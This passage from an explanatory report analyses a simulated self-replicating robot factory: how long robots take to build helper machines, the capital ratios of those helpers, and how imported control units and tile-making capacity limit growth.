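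For 1,000 robots, the total time is shortest with 604 helpers. The three stages then take about 1,200, 6,400 and 6,600 hours, or 1.6 years in total. Without helpers, the same robots would take 19 years.

As long as robots have enough parts, they can add truss-making capacity faster by copying themselves than by building truss helpers. A helper takes 10,550 hours of work and replaces 40 robots, or about 264 hours per robot replaced, while building another robot takes only 120. Robots switch to building helpers because the supply of imported parts limits the number of robots.

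Other helpers are much more worthwhile. The last column of the next table shows a capital ratio measured in construction time. A ratio above 1 means the helper takes less work to build than the robots it replaces.

| Helper | Hours for one robot to build it | Robots it replaces | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rod maker | 11,815 | 24 | 0.2 |
| Tile placer | 6,949 | 18 | 0.3 |
| Truss builder | 10,982 | 40–83 | 0.4–0.9 |
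| Truck | 936 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Harvester for loose rock | 5,656 | 500 | 11 |
| Rock crusher | 3,656 | 643 | 21 |
| Panel maker | 18,379 | 8,439 | 55 |

These ratios vary as widely as those for real factory equipment, but the evidence for them is much weaker. Most of the helpers exist only as rough designs. Jensen estimated their construction times largely by counting welds, allowing half an hour for each and usually doubling the result. He estimated that the helpers together do the work of 7.8 million robots, but he credited each truss builder with the output of five. Correcting this error lowers the total to about 6.6 million.

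In the full simulation, robots build helpers long before they stop copying themselves. After one year there are 405 robots and about 2,000 helpers, mostly vehicles. Over the next four years the number of robots only doubles, because they spend so much time on helpers and the station. In the ninth year they run out of control units and stop making robots. By the end, each robot spends all its time running seven or eight helpers.

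Materials can slow the robots' growth even when there are plenty of control units. The base station makes seven tiles of melted rock an hour, and each robot needs 13, so the station can supply only about one new robot every two hours. In one of Jensen's early simulations, 34 robots digging and 66 assembling are enough to use the station's full capacity. The simulation reaches that point after about six weeks, and the number of robots then grows at a steady rate instead of doubling. Faster growth requires more tile-making equipment.

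Each robot needs about a kilogram of imported control units and solar cells. Replacing all the helpers with robots would therefore require launching about 6,600 tons of these parts instead of 3 tons. A factory on Earth could buy more control units, so it would have less reason to build helpers with ratios below 1. But it would still be much better off with rock crushers and panel makers than with thousands more robots.
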